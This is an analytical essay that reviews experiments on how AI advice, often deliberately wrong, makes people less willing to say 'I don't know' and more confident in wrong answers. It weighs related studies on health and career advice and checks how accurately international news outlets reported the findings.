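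Someone who guesses that two cities are 300 km apart, hears 600 km and settles on 400 km has moved 100 of a possible 300 km, giving the advice a weight of one third. Average weights in older experiments were mostly between 30% and 40%. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with their participants' deference, but people in the older experiments had committed to an estimate before they saw any advice, and people in the film study had not. So some of the contrast may come from the order of events rather than anything special about AI.

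Yan (2026) tested the order directly in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigning trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were sound and half were misleading. A response counted as correct only if the trainee chose both the right teaching plan and the right reason for it.

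| Outcome | Judged first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice helped people a good deal when the advice was misleading, and any harm when it was sound was too small to detect. But it did not make them better at sensing their own mistakes. When they were wrong, their average confidence was 63 out of 100, compared with 65 for people who saw the advice first. Those who judged first were less overconfident overall mainly because they were right more often.

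An earlier experiment is less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had 150 people read witness statements and judge how likely a defendant was to be guilty. In one of the three cases, a supposed AI system contradicted the statements. Among people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment too, and both groups could confirm or change their judgments. Many who had judged first gave up a correct answer, and the share who were right fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trainee teachers may have stuck to their judgments more because they had also chosen a reason to defend, but neither experiment tested this.

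Guessing first can also have a drawback. According to Yaniv (2012), people who already hold an opinion give other people's views too little weight, and so gain less from them than they could. Whether guessing first helps overall therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In Yan's experiment, judging first gained 16.2 percentage points when the advice was misleading and lost 1.0 when it was sound. With those figures, it would help overall whenever more than about 6% of the advice was misleading. But the loss is uncertain and could have been as large as 12 points, which would raise the threshold to over 40%. Guessing first looks clearly worthwhile for questions like the film ones, where the AI was nearly always wrong, but the case is weaker for everyday questions to a good chatbot.

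### A self-test with countable results

Caswell's procedure would need only a few additions to produce a result. For each question, the tester would write down a first answer (with "I don't know" allowed), a confidence rating from 0 to 100, ChatGPT's answer, a final answer and a second confidence rating. Someone else should choose the questions, and the tester should look up the correct answers only at the end. Asked about Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, for example, a tester might answer "cat" with a confidence of 40, get "monkey" from ChatGPT, and switch to "monkey" with a confidence of 70. The pet is a cat, so the tester would have switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

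Suppose that someone does this for 40 questions and gets the following (invented) results.

| First answer | ChatGPT's answer | Questions | Times the tester switched to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| "I don't know" | Wrong | 6 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | Right | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Right | 5 | – |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | – |

Overall, ChatGPT helped the tester go from 15 right answers to 22. Nine answers changed from wrong to right, four from "I don't know" to right, and six from right to wrong. But in the ten cases where ChatGPT contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, the tester gave up the correct answer six times. The number of "I don't know" answers fell from ten to one.

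Yan counted such changes among the trainees who judged first. Of all responses given with misleading advice, 10.3% changed from right to wrong, and of all those given with sound advice, 19.5% changed from wrong to right. A self-test is more useful if it counts only the responses that could have changed in that direction, as the first two rows of the table do. The net result depends heavily on the questions. If ChatGPT had been wrong on all 40 and the tester had still given up six in ten correct answers, she would have kept only six right answers.

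A tester could add the comparison that Caswell's test lacked by tossing a coin before each question, guessing first on heads and reading ChatGPT's answer first on tails. The share of correct final answers under heads and tails would then show whether guessing first helps that person. Forty questions would be too few to show much. Even the six in ten from the table is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, and narrowing that to within ten points either way would take several hundred questions.

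## Digital Trends and TechRadar: false confidence and critical thinking

Two short news reports drew broader lessons from the study. On 20 July 2026, TechRadar published an article by Craig Hale under a headline that AI "really might be harming our critical thinking skills". Digital Trends published Manisha Priyadarshini's *Study says relying on AI can turn doubt into false confidence* on 28 July. The researchers measured confidence, and their results largely support the Digital Trends headline. They never tested participants after the AI was taken away, so their results don't show whether using it harmed critical thinking skills, as TechRadar's headline suggested it might.

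### What readers learn about the advice

The Digital Trends headline doesn't mention that the advice was wrong, but the one-sentence summary with the link describes "incorrect AI advice" that made people less accurate "yet dramatically more confident". Someone who reads both learns that the AI made mistakes, but not that the researchers had looked for questions it would get wrong.

Hale's headline and the bullet points under it leave this out too, but he explains in the article that the researchers purposely used a model with a lower accuracy rate. That is close to what happened, though they chose the questions as carefully as they chose the model. Hale never mentions that the questions were about films, and writes instead of "an answer that required critical thinking". Participants couldn't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle by reasoning. A careful participant could notice that they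 didn't know and wonder whether the AI did, but that is only a small part of critical thinking.

He also reports that only 3% of participants with AI were willing to say "I don't know", compared with 44% of those without it. Those percentages are shares of answers, not of people. In Study 1b, where the numbers come from, participants with AI declined to answer 2.6% of the time across six questions. The share of them who declined at least once could be anywhere from 2.6%, if those who declined did so on all six questions, to nearly 16%, if they each declined only once. Without AI, that share was between 44% and 100%.

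Hale's opening sentence is harder to defend. He writes that the researchers argue humans are "struggling to compete" with AI at critical thinking. The researchers didn't compare people's thinking with an AI's, and people without help did much better on these questions than the AI would have done.

Hale also turns a research question into advice at the end of the article, writing that the researchers call for more AI literacy. Marcoccia and colleagues list AI literacy as something to study, because nobody yet knows whether teaching people how language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

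### Confidence and accuracy in Study 2

The Digital Trends headline is about calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about thirty of them. Study 2 allows a rough version of this check. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions people answered, on the assumption that anyone who declined a question rated their confidence at zero.

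| Group in Study 2 | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct (%) | Gap | Confidence when answering, at most | Correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 29.6 | 27.6 | 2 | 36 | 33 |
| AI, no stakes | 75.9 | 10.0 | 66 | 77 | 10 |
| No AI, stakes | 37.7 | 33.4 | 4 | 48 | 42 |
| AI, stakes | 73.5 | 17.3 | 56 | 75 | 18 |

The assumption about zeros matters mainly for people without AI, who declined 17.3% of the questions when they had no stakes. Someone who typed "I don't know" could reasonably have chosen 100 rather than 0, meaning they were certain they didn't know. If everyone who declined had done that, average confidence on the questions they did answer would be about 15. The true average must be between 15 and 36, and these participants were right on about 33% of the questions they answered, so on average their confidence was either about right or too low. People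 with AI were right on 10%, and their confidence was about 76 whatever we assume about the declined questions.

Stakes narrowed the AI group's gap from 66 points to 56, mostly because people got more questions right.

Averages are a crude test of calibration. A better test would sort the answers by confidence and check whether people were right more often when they felt surer. The published averages don't show this, but the researchers have posted their data, so someone could check whether people with AI had any sense of which answers were bad, or were about equally sure of all of them.

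So the confidence was false, in the sense that it didn't match the results. Whether it was unreasonable is a separate matter. The three commercial chatbots that the researchers tried got 13 of 18 answers right between them, or 72%. An average confidence of 76 would have been nearly right for advice of that quality, so participants may simply have trusted the AI about as much as a leading chatbot would have deserved. (Six questions are far too few to rate a chatbot, so the close match is partly luck.)

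### Did AI turn doubt into confidence?

The phrase "turn doubt into false confidence" describes a change within one person. The researchers compared two groups, so they can conclude that access to AI raised average confidence, but they can't show how any one person's doubt changed.

The averages do suggest where most of the rise came from. Suppose again that people without AI gave a zero each time they declined to answer. Replacing those zeros with ratings of 76 would add about 13 points to the group's average (17.3% of 75.9). The other 33 points of the 46-point rise must then have come from questions that people would have answered anyway, but with less confidence. This assumes that AI made people about equally confident on both kinds of question, which is a guess. If it is roughly right, most of the doubt that AI removed in Study 2 was about answers people would have given anyway, which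 headlines about "I don't know" leave out.

It is also unclear what the ratings measured. A person who copies "Fiat 500" from the screen and then chooses 80 may be reporting trust in the AI more than in their own knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their result to earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, apparently because they confused what they could look up with what they knew. Hale presents that earlier finding as something the new paper revealed. The researchers suspect that chatbots carry a greater risk than search engines, since a search may turn up sources that disagree, while a chatbot gives one answer.

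People can also be confident in an answer while losing confidence in themselves. In *Study Finds AI Use Eats Away at Users' Confidence in Their Own Brains*, Wilkins describes research that linked chatbot use to lower confidence in one's independent reasoning. That could be consistent with the film results, since people who doubt their own memory have more reason to believe the AI.

People may also miss chances to notice a mistake. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. Many copied in the question and accepted the reply. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that having to ask several times might give people more cues for judging their own performance. In the film experiments, participants saw one short reply per question and couldn't ask a follow-up, though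 a second stored reply would often have contradicted the first, as with the animal on the pirate ship.

### An experiment in which advice lowered confidence

In August 2026 the journal *Decision Support Systems* published an experiment with nearly the opposite result. Salvador (2026) describes it in the Market Business News article *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, of Ivey Business School, had 440 people play a money-sharing game. After a short conversation with another player, each participant decided how much money to give that player, then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence in the prediction. They then saw an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, had the chance to change their prediction, and rated their confidence again.

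The researchers set the "AI" estimate above or below each participant's prediction so that it always disagreed, and no AI had analysed the conversation. In an invented example, a participant might have predicted $6 with a confidence of 70, seen an estimate of $3, kept the $6 prediction and lowered their confidence to 55. On average, confidence fell after participants saw the advice, and fell further among those who rejected it.

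*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2025 conference paper by Soleimanof and Neufeld, had already reported that AI advice can "paradoxically decrease user confidence". The decrease is paradoxical only if one expects advice to reassure people. The film researchers point out that a conflicting opinion normally makes people less sure. The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why it did so in only one of them.

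| | Film experiment (Study 2) | Money-sharing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing advice | None recorded | Everyone made a prediction |
| Advice | Usually wrong, whatever the person thought | Always different from the person's prediction |
| What people had to go on | Memory of a film they may not have seen | A conversation they had just had |
| Confidence comparison | People with AI and people without it | The same people before and after advice |
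| Result | Much higher with AI | Lower after advice |

The first two rows probably matter most. For someone with no idea what pet Asenath has, the reply "monkey" contradicts nothing and provides an answer to feel confident about. In the money-sharing game, everyone had already committed to a number, and the supposed AI told them it was wrong. On this reading, AI advice can raise or lower confidence, depending on whether the person already has a view. Neither experiment tested that directly, and it can't be the whole explanation, because some of the film participants must have had a correct answer in mind and dropped it.

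The August result also has a weakness that the July one lacks. Every participant received advice, so there was no group that simply rated its confidence twice. People may become less sure of a prediction when asked to reconsider it, even if nobody disagrees with them. Confidence may have fallen more among people who rejected the advice because they started with more of it, as people who stick to their answers often do.

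Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. In that group, 48% of those with low confidence moved toward the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. This was sensible, since the people most likely to be wrong were the most willing to listen. The film participants without AI had suitably low confidence on average, so doubt could have helped them in the same way. But doubting one's own answer is useful only alongside some doubt about the adviser, and in this case the advice was nearly always wrong, so listening to it made matters worse.

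A fairer test of the Digital Trends headline would combine the two designs. Participants would answer a film question (or decline) and rate their confidence, then do both again after seeing the AI's reply. A second group would go through the same steps without a reply. The researchers could then analyze people who started with no answer separately from people whose answer the AI contradicted. Asking for a first answer might itself make people harder to mislead, as it did with Yan's trainee teachers, so the effect could be smaller than in Study 2.

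### Willingness and skill

Supporting the TechRadar headline requires evidence about how people manage without AI after using it. Someone who accepts a wrong answer because it is on the screen may still be as able to question it as they were before using AI.

The researchers concluded that AI changes "willingness, not capacity", which suggests that people have not lost a skill. Accuracy rose when money was at stake, which gives this conclusion some support, as does a fall in requests for advice in Study 3, from 5.3 of the six questions to 4.5. Hale mentions the incentives but describes them as incentives "to be more honest", which makes the wrong answers sound like lies. People were paid for accuracy, and most of them probably believed the answers they typed.

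Still, the researchers' conclusion doesn't prove the headline wrong. A few minutes with a chatbot could hardly weaken anyone's critical thinking, so a study this short would miss the harm even if years of use did cause it. It is also plausible that people who are unwilling to check answers get out of practice and become unable to. "Might" is a fair word for that possibility, but Hale's headline presents it as the study's finding.

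Surveys come closer to the subject. Verdict's *AI making people less intelligent* describes one by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School, who asked 666 people in the UK about their use of AI and measured their critical thinking. People who used AI more scored lower, particularly younger ones. A survey at one point in time can't show whether AI weakened their thinking or whether people who find such thinking difficult turn to AI more often.

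### Testing people after the AI has gone

An experiment at the MIT Media Lab did test people without AI after they had used it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, in each of the three sessions participants first judged some items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

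The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. If a participant had misjudged an item, it tried to change their mind with evidence, over as many as nine rounds of conversation. The researchers had tested the system on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so the advice was good, which made this study almost the reverse of the film study.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21% when people had the chatbot's help. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start of the study. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* gives this drop as 15 percentage points, which is not the same. From a hypothetical starting accuracy of 70%, a fall of 15.3% would take people to 59%, and a fall of 15.3 points to about 55%. Guessing would get 50%, so either would be a serious decline.

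About a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes even as performance declined. This is also a kind of false confidence, but in an ability rather than a single answer, and it arose with an AI that was usually right.

These results support the TechRadar headline better than the July study does, but the study had no control group. All 67 people used the chatbot, and without a group that judged news unaided for a month, nobody can tell how much of the decline came from AI rather than boredom or harder items in the last session. The researchers also used only about 50 news items, and MIT News notes that the study focused on the United States and the United Kingdom.

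Participants also judged items alone at the beginning of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, and Rani and colleagues found no significant change in those scores over the month. If participants had lost skill, we would expect them to do worse there too. They may instead have been tired after a long conversation, or still in the habit of waiting for the chatbot's verdict, and recovered before the next session. But the test at the beginning could have missed a real decline, because each person judged only four items at that stage. The experiment shows most clearly that a month of good AI advice didn't teach people to spot fakes by themselves; the evidence that it made them worse is weaker.

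The style of the conversation may also matter. Participants tended to do better alone later on when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions, although the questions slowed them down at the time. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to think things through may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions. Valdemar Danry, who led the study with Anku Rani, contrasts AIs that "tell" with AIs that "ask". In the film experiments, the AI only told participants things and never asked whether they had seen the film.

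## IBM and the step from film questions to health and career advice

The July study matters much more if its results also apply to questions about symptoms or job offers, because few people ask a chatbot about the pets in animated films. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

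IBM was publishing warnings about confident AI errors before the study appeared. In *Can we trust the machines?*, published on the company's website, Brodsky complained that AI systems "speak with conviction when they should hesitate", and pointed to false statements in legal filings, financial analyses and news summaries. Brodsky was criticizing how AI presents its answers, whereas the film experiments studied what people do with them. IBM sells AI to cautious businesses, so it has a commercial reason to stress that some AI can't be trusted, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

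In September 2025, IBM also had the polling firm Censuswide ask 2,257 adults in the UK and Ireland about relying on AI. Most were not confident about making decisions based on AI input alone, according to *Consumers turn to AI in UK's information vacuum* (2025). They sound more cautious than the film participants were, but a poll records how people think they would behave. The film participants might have given the same answer before they saw the first reply.

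### Would the effect appear on other subjects?

Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily supplies a confident answer. That follows if a fluent reply alone makes people more willing to answer, but the other possible explanations might not apply as well to other subjects. If participants copied the AI mainly because it was quicker than thinking, they would probably take more care over a lump in the neck. If they copied it because they trusted it, the effect should depend on how much they trust it on that subject.

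*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an experiment in which 477 adults encountered a chatbot called Aida that made false claims about health. Participants readily believed the claims, and a chatty, humanlike style made them more confident in the false advice. Checking the facts protected them, but only about half did so. The film researchers suspected that the way an answer reads affects how people treat it, but they never varied the style of the AI's replies. This experiment gives their suspicion some separate support.

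An earlier study by Shruthi Shekar and collaborators at MIT, IBM and other institutions had a similar result. It tested how people responded to medical advice from GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, using questions from a health website. People tended to trust the AI's advice more than doctors', even when it was low quality, according to Jikguard's *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*. But believing bad advice is not quite the same as no longer saying "I don't know", since some of these people may already have held a mistaken view.

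Other research shows people giving AI too little weight. In one experiment, more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool trained on about a quarter of a million X-rays. The tool alone did better than about three quarters of radiologists, yet they didn't respond to it as much as they should have, one of the researchers told MIT IDE, the university's digital economy initiative. Later in July, Capraro's university announced a similar finding about advice in general. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) says that people make too little use of good suggestions.

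These findings fit the film results if deference depends on what people already know. Radiologists have spent years learning to judge X-rays for themselves, while few participants can have had any view about the turtle in *Momo*. If deference does depend on knowledge, the film results should apply best to subjects people know little about, which for most patients includes medicine. It is less clear how well they apply to career advice, because people know a lot about their own work and what they want from it, but may know little about an industry they hope to enter.

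### How reliability changes the arithmetic

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test AI advice that is usually right. Participants without AI or stakes got 27.5% of the questions right, so copying an AI would improve their accuracy whenever the AI was right more often than that. Copying an AI that is right 80% of the time would raise their accuracy by 52.5 percentage points, while copying one that is right 9% of the time would lower it by 18.5 points. Film participants with access to AI and no stakes were themselves right about 9% of the time.

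The next table also includes wrong answers. The first row gives the averages from Studies 2 to 4, and the other rows show what the results would be if the person copied every reply.

| Per hundred questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27.5 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| Copying an AI that is right 9% of the time | 9 | 91 | 0 |
| Copying an AI that is right 40% of the time | 40 | 60 | 0 |
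| Copying an AI that is right 80% of the time | 80 | 20 | 0 |

People who use an AI that is right 40% of the time give more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they no longer decline to answer any questions. They give fewer wrong answers than they would without AI only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time. For film trivia, the extra right answers may be worth the extra wrong ones, but a wrong answer about chest pain can do far more harm than a right one does good.

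Real people don't copy everything. In Shaw and Nave's experiments with logic puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. If *r* is the share of replies that are right, and people who reject a wrong reply then do as well as the film participants did alone, their accuracy is

0.927 × *r* + 0.202 × (1 − *r*) × 0.275.

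That gives about 75% for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 13% for one that is right 9% of the time. The estimate is rough, since people probably reject wrong replies most often when they know the answer. But people follow right and wrong replies at similar rates, so how well they do still depends largely on how often the AI is right.

The drop in accuracy in the film study therefore depended on which questions the researchers chose, but the drop in "I don't know" answers may not have. Participants got no feedback, so someone who had never seen *Momo* could not tell a right reply from a wrong one and would presumably have typed in either. Participants who did know the answer would also have had less reason to hesitate with better advice, because it would have contradicted them less often. On this reasoning, "I don't know" would have nearly disappeared with a reliable AI too, though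 giving an answer would then have been sensible for many questions.

Following the AI wouldn't be sensible for every question. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong one loses *c* units, and declining to answer gains and loses nothing. Following an AI that is right 80% of the time then gains 0.8 − 0.2*c* on average, which is negative when *c* is above 4. In the film study *c* was 1, because the bonus and the penalty were both ten cents. The harm from mistaking a heart attack for indigestion is far more than four times the benefit of correctly recognising indigestion, so people with a fairly good AI still need to be able to say that they don't know.

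The untested part would be simple to study by showing different groups AI advice that is right 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, with the same questions and style of reply. If all three groups declined to answer equally rarely, the availability of advice would explain the film result better than the quality of the advice. Researchers could also tell half of each group after every question whether the AI was right, to see whether people start declining again once they learn that it is unreliable.

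### When people ask a chatbot about symptoms

In a large study of health advice, people did badly when using chatbots that did well on their own. *Nature Medicine* published the Oxford-led experiment, which had 1,298 UK participants, in February 2026. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a chatbot, gave everyone medical scenarios, and asked what condition might be responsible and where to seek care.

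On their own, the chatbots got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, according to AIhub (2026). People using them identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, Marcus reports in *Please don't trust your chatbot for medical advice*. Chatbot users were in fact less likely than people without a chatbot to identify the condition, and no better at deciding where to seek care, according to mindbodygreen's *Having AI at Your Fingertips Doesn't Mean Better Medical Choices*.

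About half of the mistakes appeared to come from participants who left out relevant symptoms or gave the chatbot too little information, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). As a hypothetical example, someone with a sudden severe headache and a stiff neck might type only "bad headache, what should I take?" A chatbot could reasonably respond with advice about painkillers, which could be dangerous for that person. According to mindbodygreen, other participants overlooked or misunderstood important details in the replies, or got several possible diagnoses and couldn't tell which one mattered.

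The Star calls the missing information "user error", which is a little unfair to the participants. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but a good doctor asks about them. Marcus argues that chatbots can't conduct a clinical interview, so they don't ask the right questions. People can also mislead a chatbot by asking a question that contains a mistake. Duke University School of Medicine reports that Monica Agrawal, who studies such conversations at the university, finds that people ask what dose of a drug to take when the drug or the diagnosis may be wrong.

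Participants in the film experiments did about as well as they would have by copying the AI, but those in the health study did far worse than the chatbots did alone. A chatbot's high test score is therefore a poor guide to *r* in the worked example, because *r* has to describe the advice that people actually receive and understand. A patient who hears that a chatbot gets 95% of medical cases right, and trusts it accordingly, could be badly overconfident even if that figure is correct.

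The health study makes the July findings more worrying in one respect, because AI failed to help even though nobody had picked questions it would get wrong. But its main results concern people's accuracy and don't show whether the chatbots made anyone less willing to admit they didn't know what was wrong.

### Whether newer models would help

OpenAI, which has withdrawn the model used in the study, replied that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions. The Star reports that a spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models made far fewer common mistakes, including hallucinations and errors in potentially urgent situations. Meta did not respond to the newspaper.

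The reply is plausible but covers only part of the problem. The older models already did very well when given the full case, so a newer model would have to do better with an incomplete one, either by asking for the missing symptoms or by explaining what it can't judge without them.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham published a test of chatbots in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. The Week's *Are AI chatbots giving you the wrong diagnosis?* (2026) covered it under a headline about a "50% error risk". AI Directory describes what appears to be the same test. The models often settled on a single answer too early, when they had little information. With more complete cases, failure rates for the final diagnosis fell below 40%, and the best models were more than 90% accurate. A single error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone whose symptoms have just started.

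That fits the Oxford-led study's finding about missing information, but it doesn't settle OpenAI's claim, because the researchers supplied the details of each case. Testing that claim would require repeating the experiment with ordinary people and current models. The researchers could also record how often the chatbot asks a follow-up question and whether people then supply the symptom they had left out.

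Another audit, by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, is even less suited to testing the reply. Cha reports in *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* that five chatbots got just over half of 250 health questions right. However, the researchers used free versions from February 2025 and worded their prompts to push the chatbots toward misleading answers. AIhub defends those conditions as realistic because most people use free versions and few word their health questions carefully, but a carelessly worded question is different from one designed to produce a bad answer.

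### Career advice has no answer key

Surveys of how people use AI for career advice are easy to mistake for evidence that it influences their decisions. YourTango's *ChatGPT Is Now Making 1 In 3 People's Career Decisions* describes a 2025 survey in which people used the chatbot for tasks such as finding well-paid fields that are short of workers. It also reports that most people remained wary of what the chatbot told them. The headline claims too much, because a person can look up growing industries with ChatGPT and still make the decision alone.

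*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) offers better evidence, from an experiment that compared people who got personal advice from a chatbot with people who had a general conversation with one. This is a good comparison because chatting might cheer people up whatever the advice. People readily followed the advice, but it didn't improve their well-being. That doesn't mean the advice was bad, because well-being is a rough measure of advice quality. A good career decision, for example, can make someone's life harder for a year before making it better.

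Blunt measures are hard to avoid in studies of career advice, because good advice is hard to identify even afterwards. Anyone with a copy of *Momo* can check the colour of the turtle in a few minutes. But suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether to leave a hospital for a better-paid job at a start-up, and takes the job. If the company closes two years later, the advice may still have been reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. If the job goes well, the nurse never learns how staying would have turned out. A friend with different savings or children at school might rightly have stayed.

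The nurse therefore gets little feedback on whether to trust the chatbot. When outcomes come late, it is also easy to blame bad luck or the employer for the results of poor advice. The film participants were in a similar position because they never learned which replies were wrong, but the nurse's uncertainty can last for years.

Some parts of a career question have right answers, including the notice period in a contract, the qualifications a job requires and the usual salary. Researchers could adapt the film experiment to these by giving people wrong replies about facts such as licensing rules and counting how often they say they don't know. The result would show whether false confidence extends to the facts behind a career decision, but not whether the decision was right.

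### What "I don't know" means outside a quiz

Participants who declined to answer a film question moved on to the next one. A person with symptoms can't do that, because staying at home is also a decision. Saying "I don't know what this is" is usually useful when it leads the person to call a doctor, or to go to an emergency department if the symptoms are alarming. If a chatbot replaces that doubt with a wrong but reassuring explanation, the person may lose the reason to seek help. A chatbot could also persuade someone who would have ignored a serious symptom to get it checked. Cha gives a figure of 14% for those who would use a chatbot instead of seeing a physician.

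In medicine, a patient may also be unsure because research hasn't settled the question. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, points out that many everyday questions, such as whether magnesium helps with sleep, have had far less research than vaccines. McNeil, who founded the health evidence service Metafact, worries that a fluent AI answer can hide this when it is given in private, where nobody else can see it and object. On such questions a doctor may not know either, and the patient may have to choose between trying something cheap and low-risk and doing nothing.

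Clinicians also need AI tools that can say some version of "I don't know". CancerConnect, discussing a May 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggests that AI tools should be especially ready to express doubt about serious matters such as cancer treatment, and should then ask a clinician to step in. This works only if the clinician has time to respond. Agrawal advises patients to treat a chatbot's answer as a starting point and check its sources, but she recognises that many people lack the time or inclination to do so.

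With a job offer, "I don't know" usually means asking the employer for another week, talking to someone who does the work, or turning the offer down for now. The person may lose the job by waiting, a risk that participants in the film study didn't face when they declined to decide. Waiting makes sense when the person could learn something in that week that might change the decision, such as how long the start-up can keep paying salaries.

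## International coverage and the OECD incident record

Within three days of The Next Web's article, outlets had covered the study in Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hungarian, and in English from Pakistan. Nearly all of them repeated percentages that early reports had combined from different experiments. The outlets differed mainly in what they told readers about the AI's advice and how far their headlines went beyond the results. The study is also labelled an "AI incident" in a database of harm from AI run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

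### Italian reports about habitual users

Quattrociocchi and Capraro both work in Italy, and Italian outlets picked up their study quickly. On 20 July the school news site Orizzonte Scuola ran an article, which the aggregator Zazoom listed the same day as *Intelligenza artificiale e l'inganno della perfezione* (2026). According to the summary on Zazoom, "daily use" of AI software can make people less likely to recognise that they don't know something. A day later the news and gossip site Dagospia reprinted a story from the news agency ANSA under the headline *L'intelligenza artificiale ci sta trasformando in un branco di egomani rincoglioniti* (2026), roughly "AI is turning us into a pack of dim-witted egomaniacs". ANSA's text is much calmer than that headline, but it also refers to "systematic" use of AI and to people who rely on it "frequently".

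The researchers didn't compare frequent users with occasional ones, and their experiments suggest that one short session is enough to produce the effect. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month could conclude from ANSA's version that the finding doesn't apply to them.

ANSA also writes that 27% of people without AI gave "the correct answer", although the study asked more than one question. *La trampa de confiar en las respuestas de IA* (2026), from RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish-language service, wrongly presents the 44% and 3% as shares of participants, as TechRadar did. *Con las IA es más difícil decir "no lo se"* (2026), published a day earlier by the Argentine technology site RedUSERS, correctly reports that people without AI declined to answer "on 44% of occasions".

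RedUSERS and RT en Español explain that the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. ANSA leaves that out and quotes the paper's title, which says that AI advice has this effect "even when the advice is wrong". A reader could easily take that to mean the advice was only occasionally wrong.

### The Pakistani and Hungarian headlines

By 22 July, ProPakistani had published the most insulting English headline, *AI is Making People 3x More Stupid But 2x More Confident*. The researchers didn't measure stupidity, and not knowing what pet Asenath has doesn't make a person stupid.

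The "3x" doesn't work as arithmetic either. People with AI and no stakes got about a third as many questions right, and the figure of three comes only from inverting that ratio. A measure of stupidity would presumably count failures instead. The share of questions that people failed to get right, including those they declined, rose by a quarter, from 72.5% to 90.8%, and the share they answered wrongly doubled.

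The article is much better than its headline. ProPakistani reports that the researchers picked questions on which AI usually fails, and it takes the numbers of experiments and participants from the paper's abstract. It doesn't mention that the paper is a preprint. It also says that some participants "changed their answers" after asking the AI, but each person answered each question only once.

The Hungarian computer magazine PCWPlus published the most careful of these reports on 22 July. Its headline, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, means "Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate". It is very close to The Next Web's headline, but the word "wrong" fixes that headline's main problem by making clear that the claim is not about AI advice in general.

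PCWPlus also reports that the study included five experiments with 3,132 participants and that the paper is awaiting peer review. It explains the ten-cent payments and gives separate results for the experiment in which advice appeared automatically. It says the fall from 44% to 3% comes from one experiment and warns that the effect might be different with an AI that is usually right.

PCWPlus wrongly presents the rise in confidence as a combined result, although only Study 2 measured confidence. It also ends by saying that the researchers' most important warning is that people could gradually lose the habit of saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues raise that possibility at the end of their paper, but they didn't test it.

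### Where the articles got their information

The table compares these reports with a short item from a Chinese technology site, DoNews' *研究发现AI建议削弱人类承认“我不知道”的能力*. The last column is partly inference.

| Outlet and date (2026) | Headline in English | Says the AI was wrong by design? | Sample size | Status of the paper | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedUSERS, Argentina, 20 July | With AI it is harder to say "I don't know" | Yes | No | Links to the preprint without explaining its status | The preprint and a news report |
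| DoNews, China, 20 July | Study finds AI advice weakens people's ability to admit "I don't know" | No, only that it was often wrong | No | No | News reports |
| Dagospia, Italy, 21 July (ANSA text) | AI is turning us into a pack of dim-witted egomaniacs | No | No | Says it is on the Open Science Framework, a research-sharing site | Early reports or a statement to the press |
| RT en Español, Russia, 21 July | The trap of trusting AI answers | Yes | No | No | The Next Web, which it links to |
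| PCWPlus, Hungary, 22 July | Wrong AI advice made people three times less accurate | Yes | 3,132 | Awaiting peer review | The paper |
| ProPakistani, Pakistan, by 22 July | AI is making people 3x more stupid but 2x more confident | Yes | 3,132 | No | The Next Web and the abstract |

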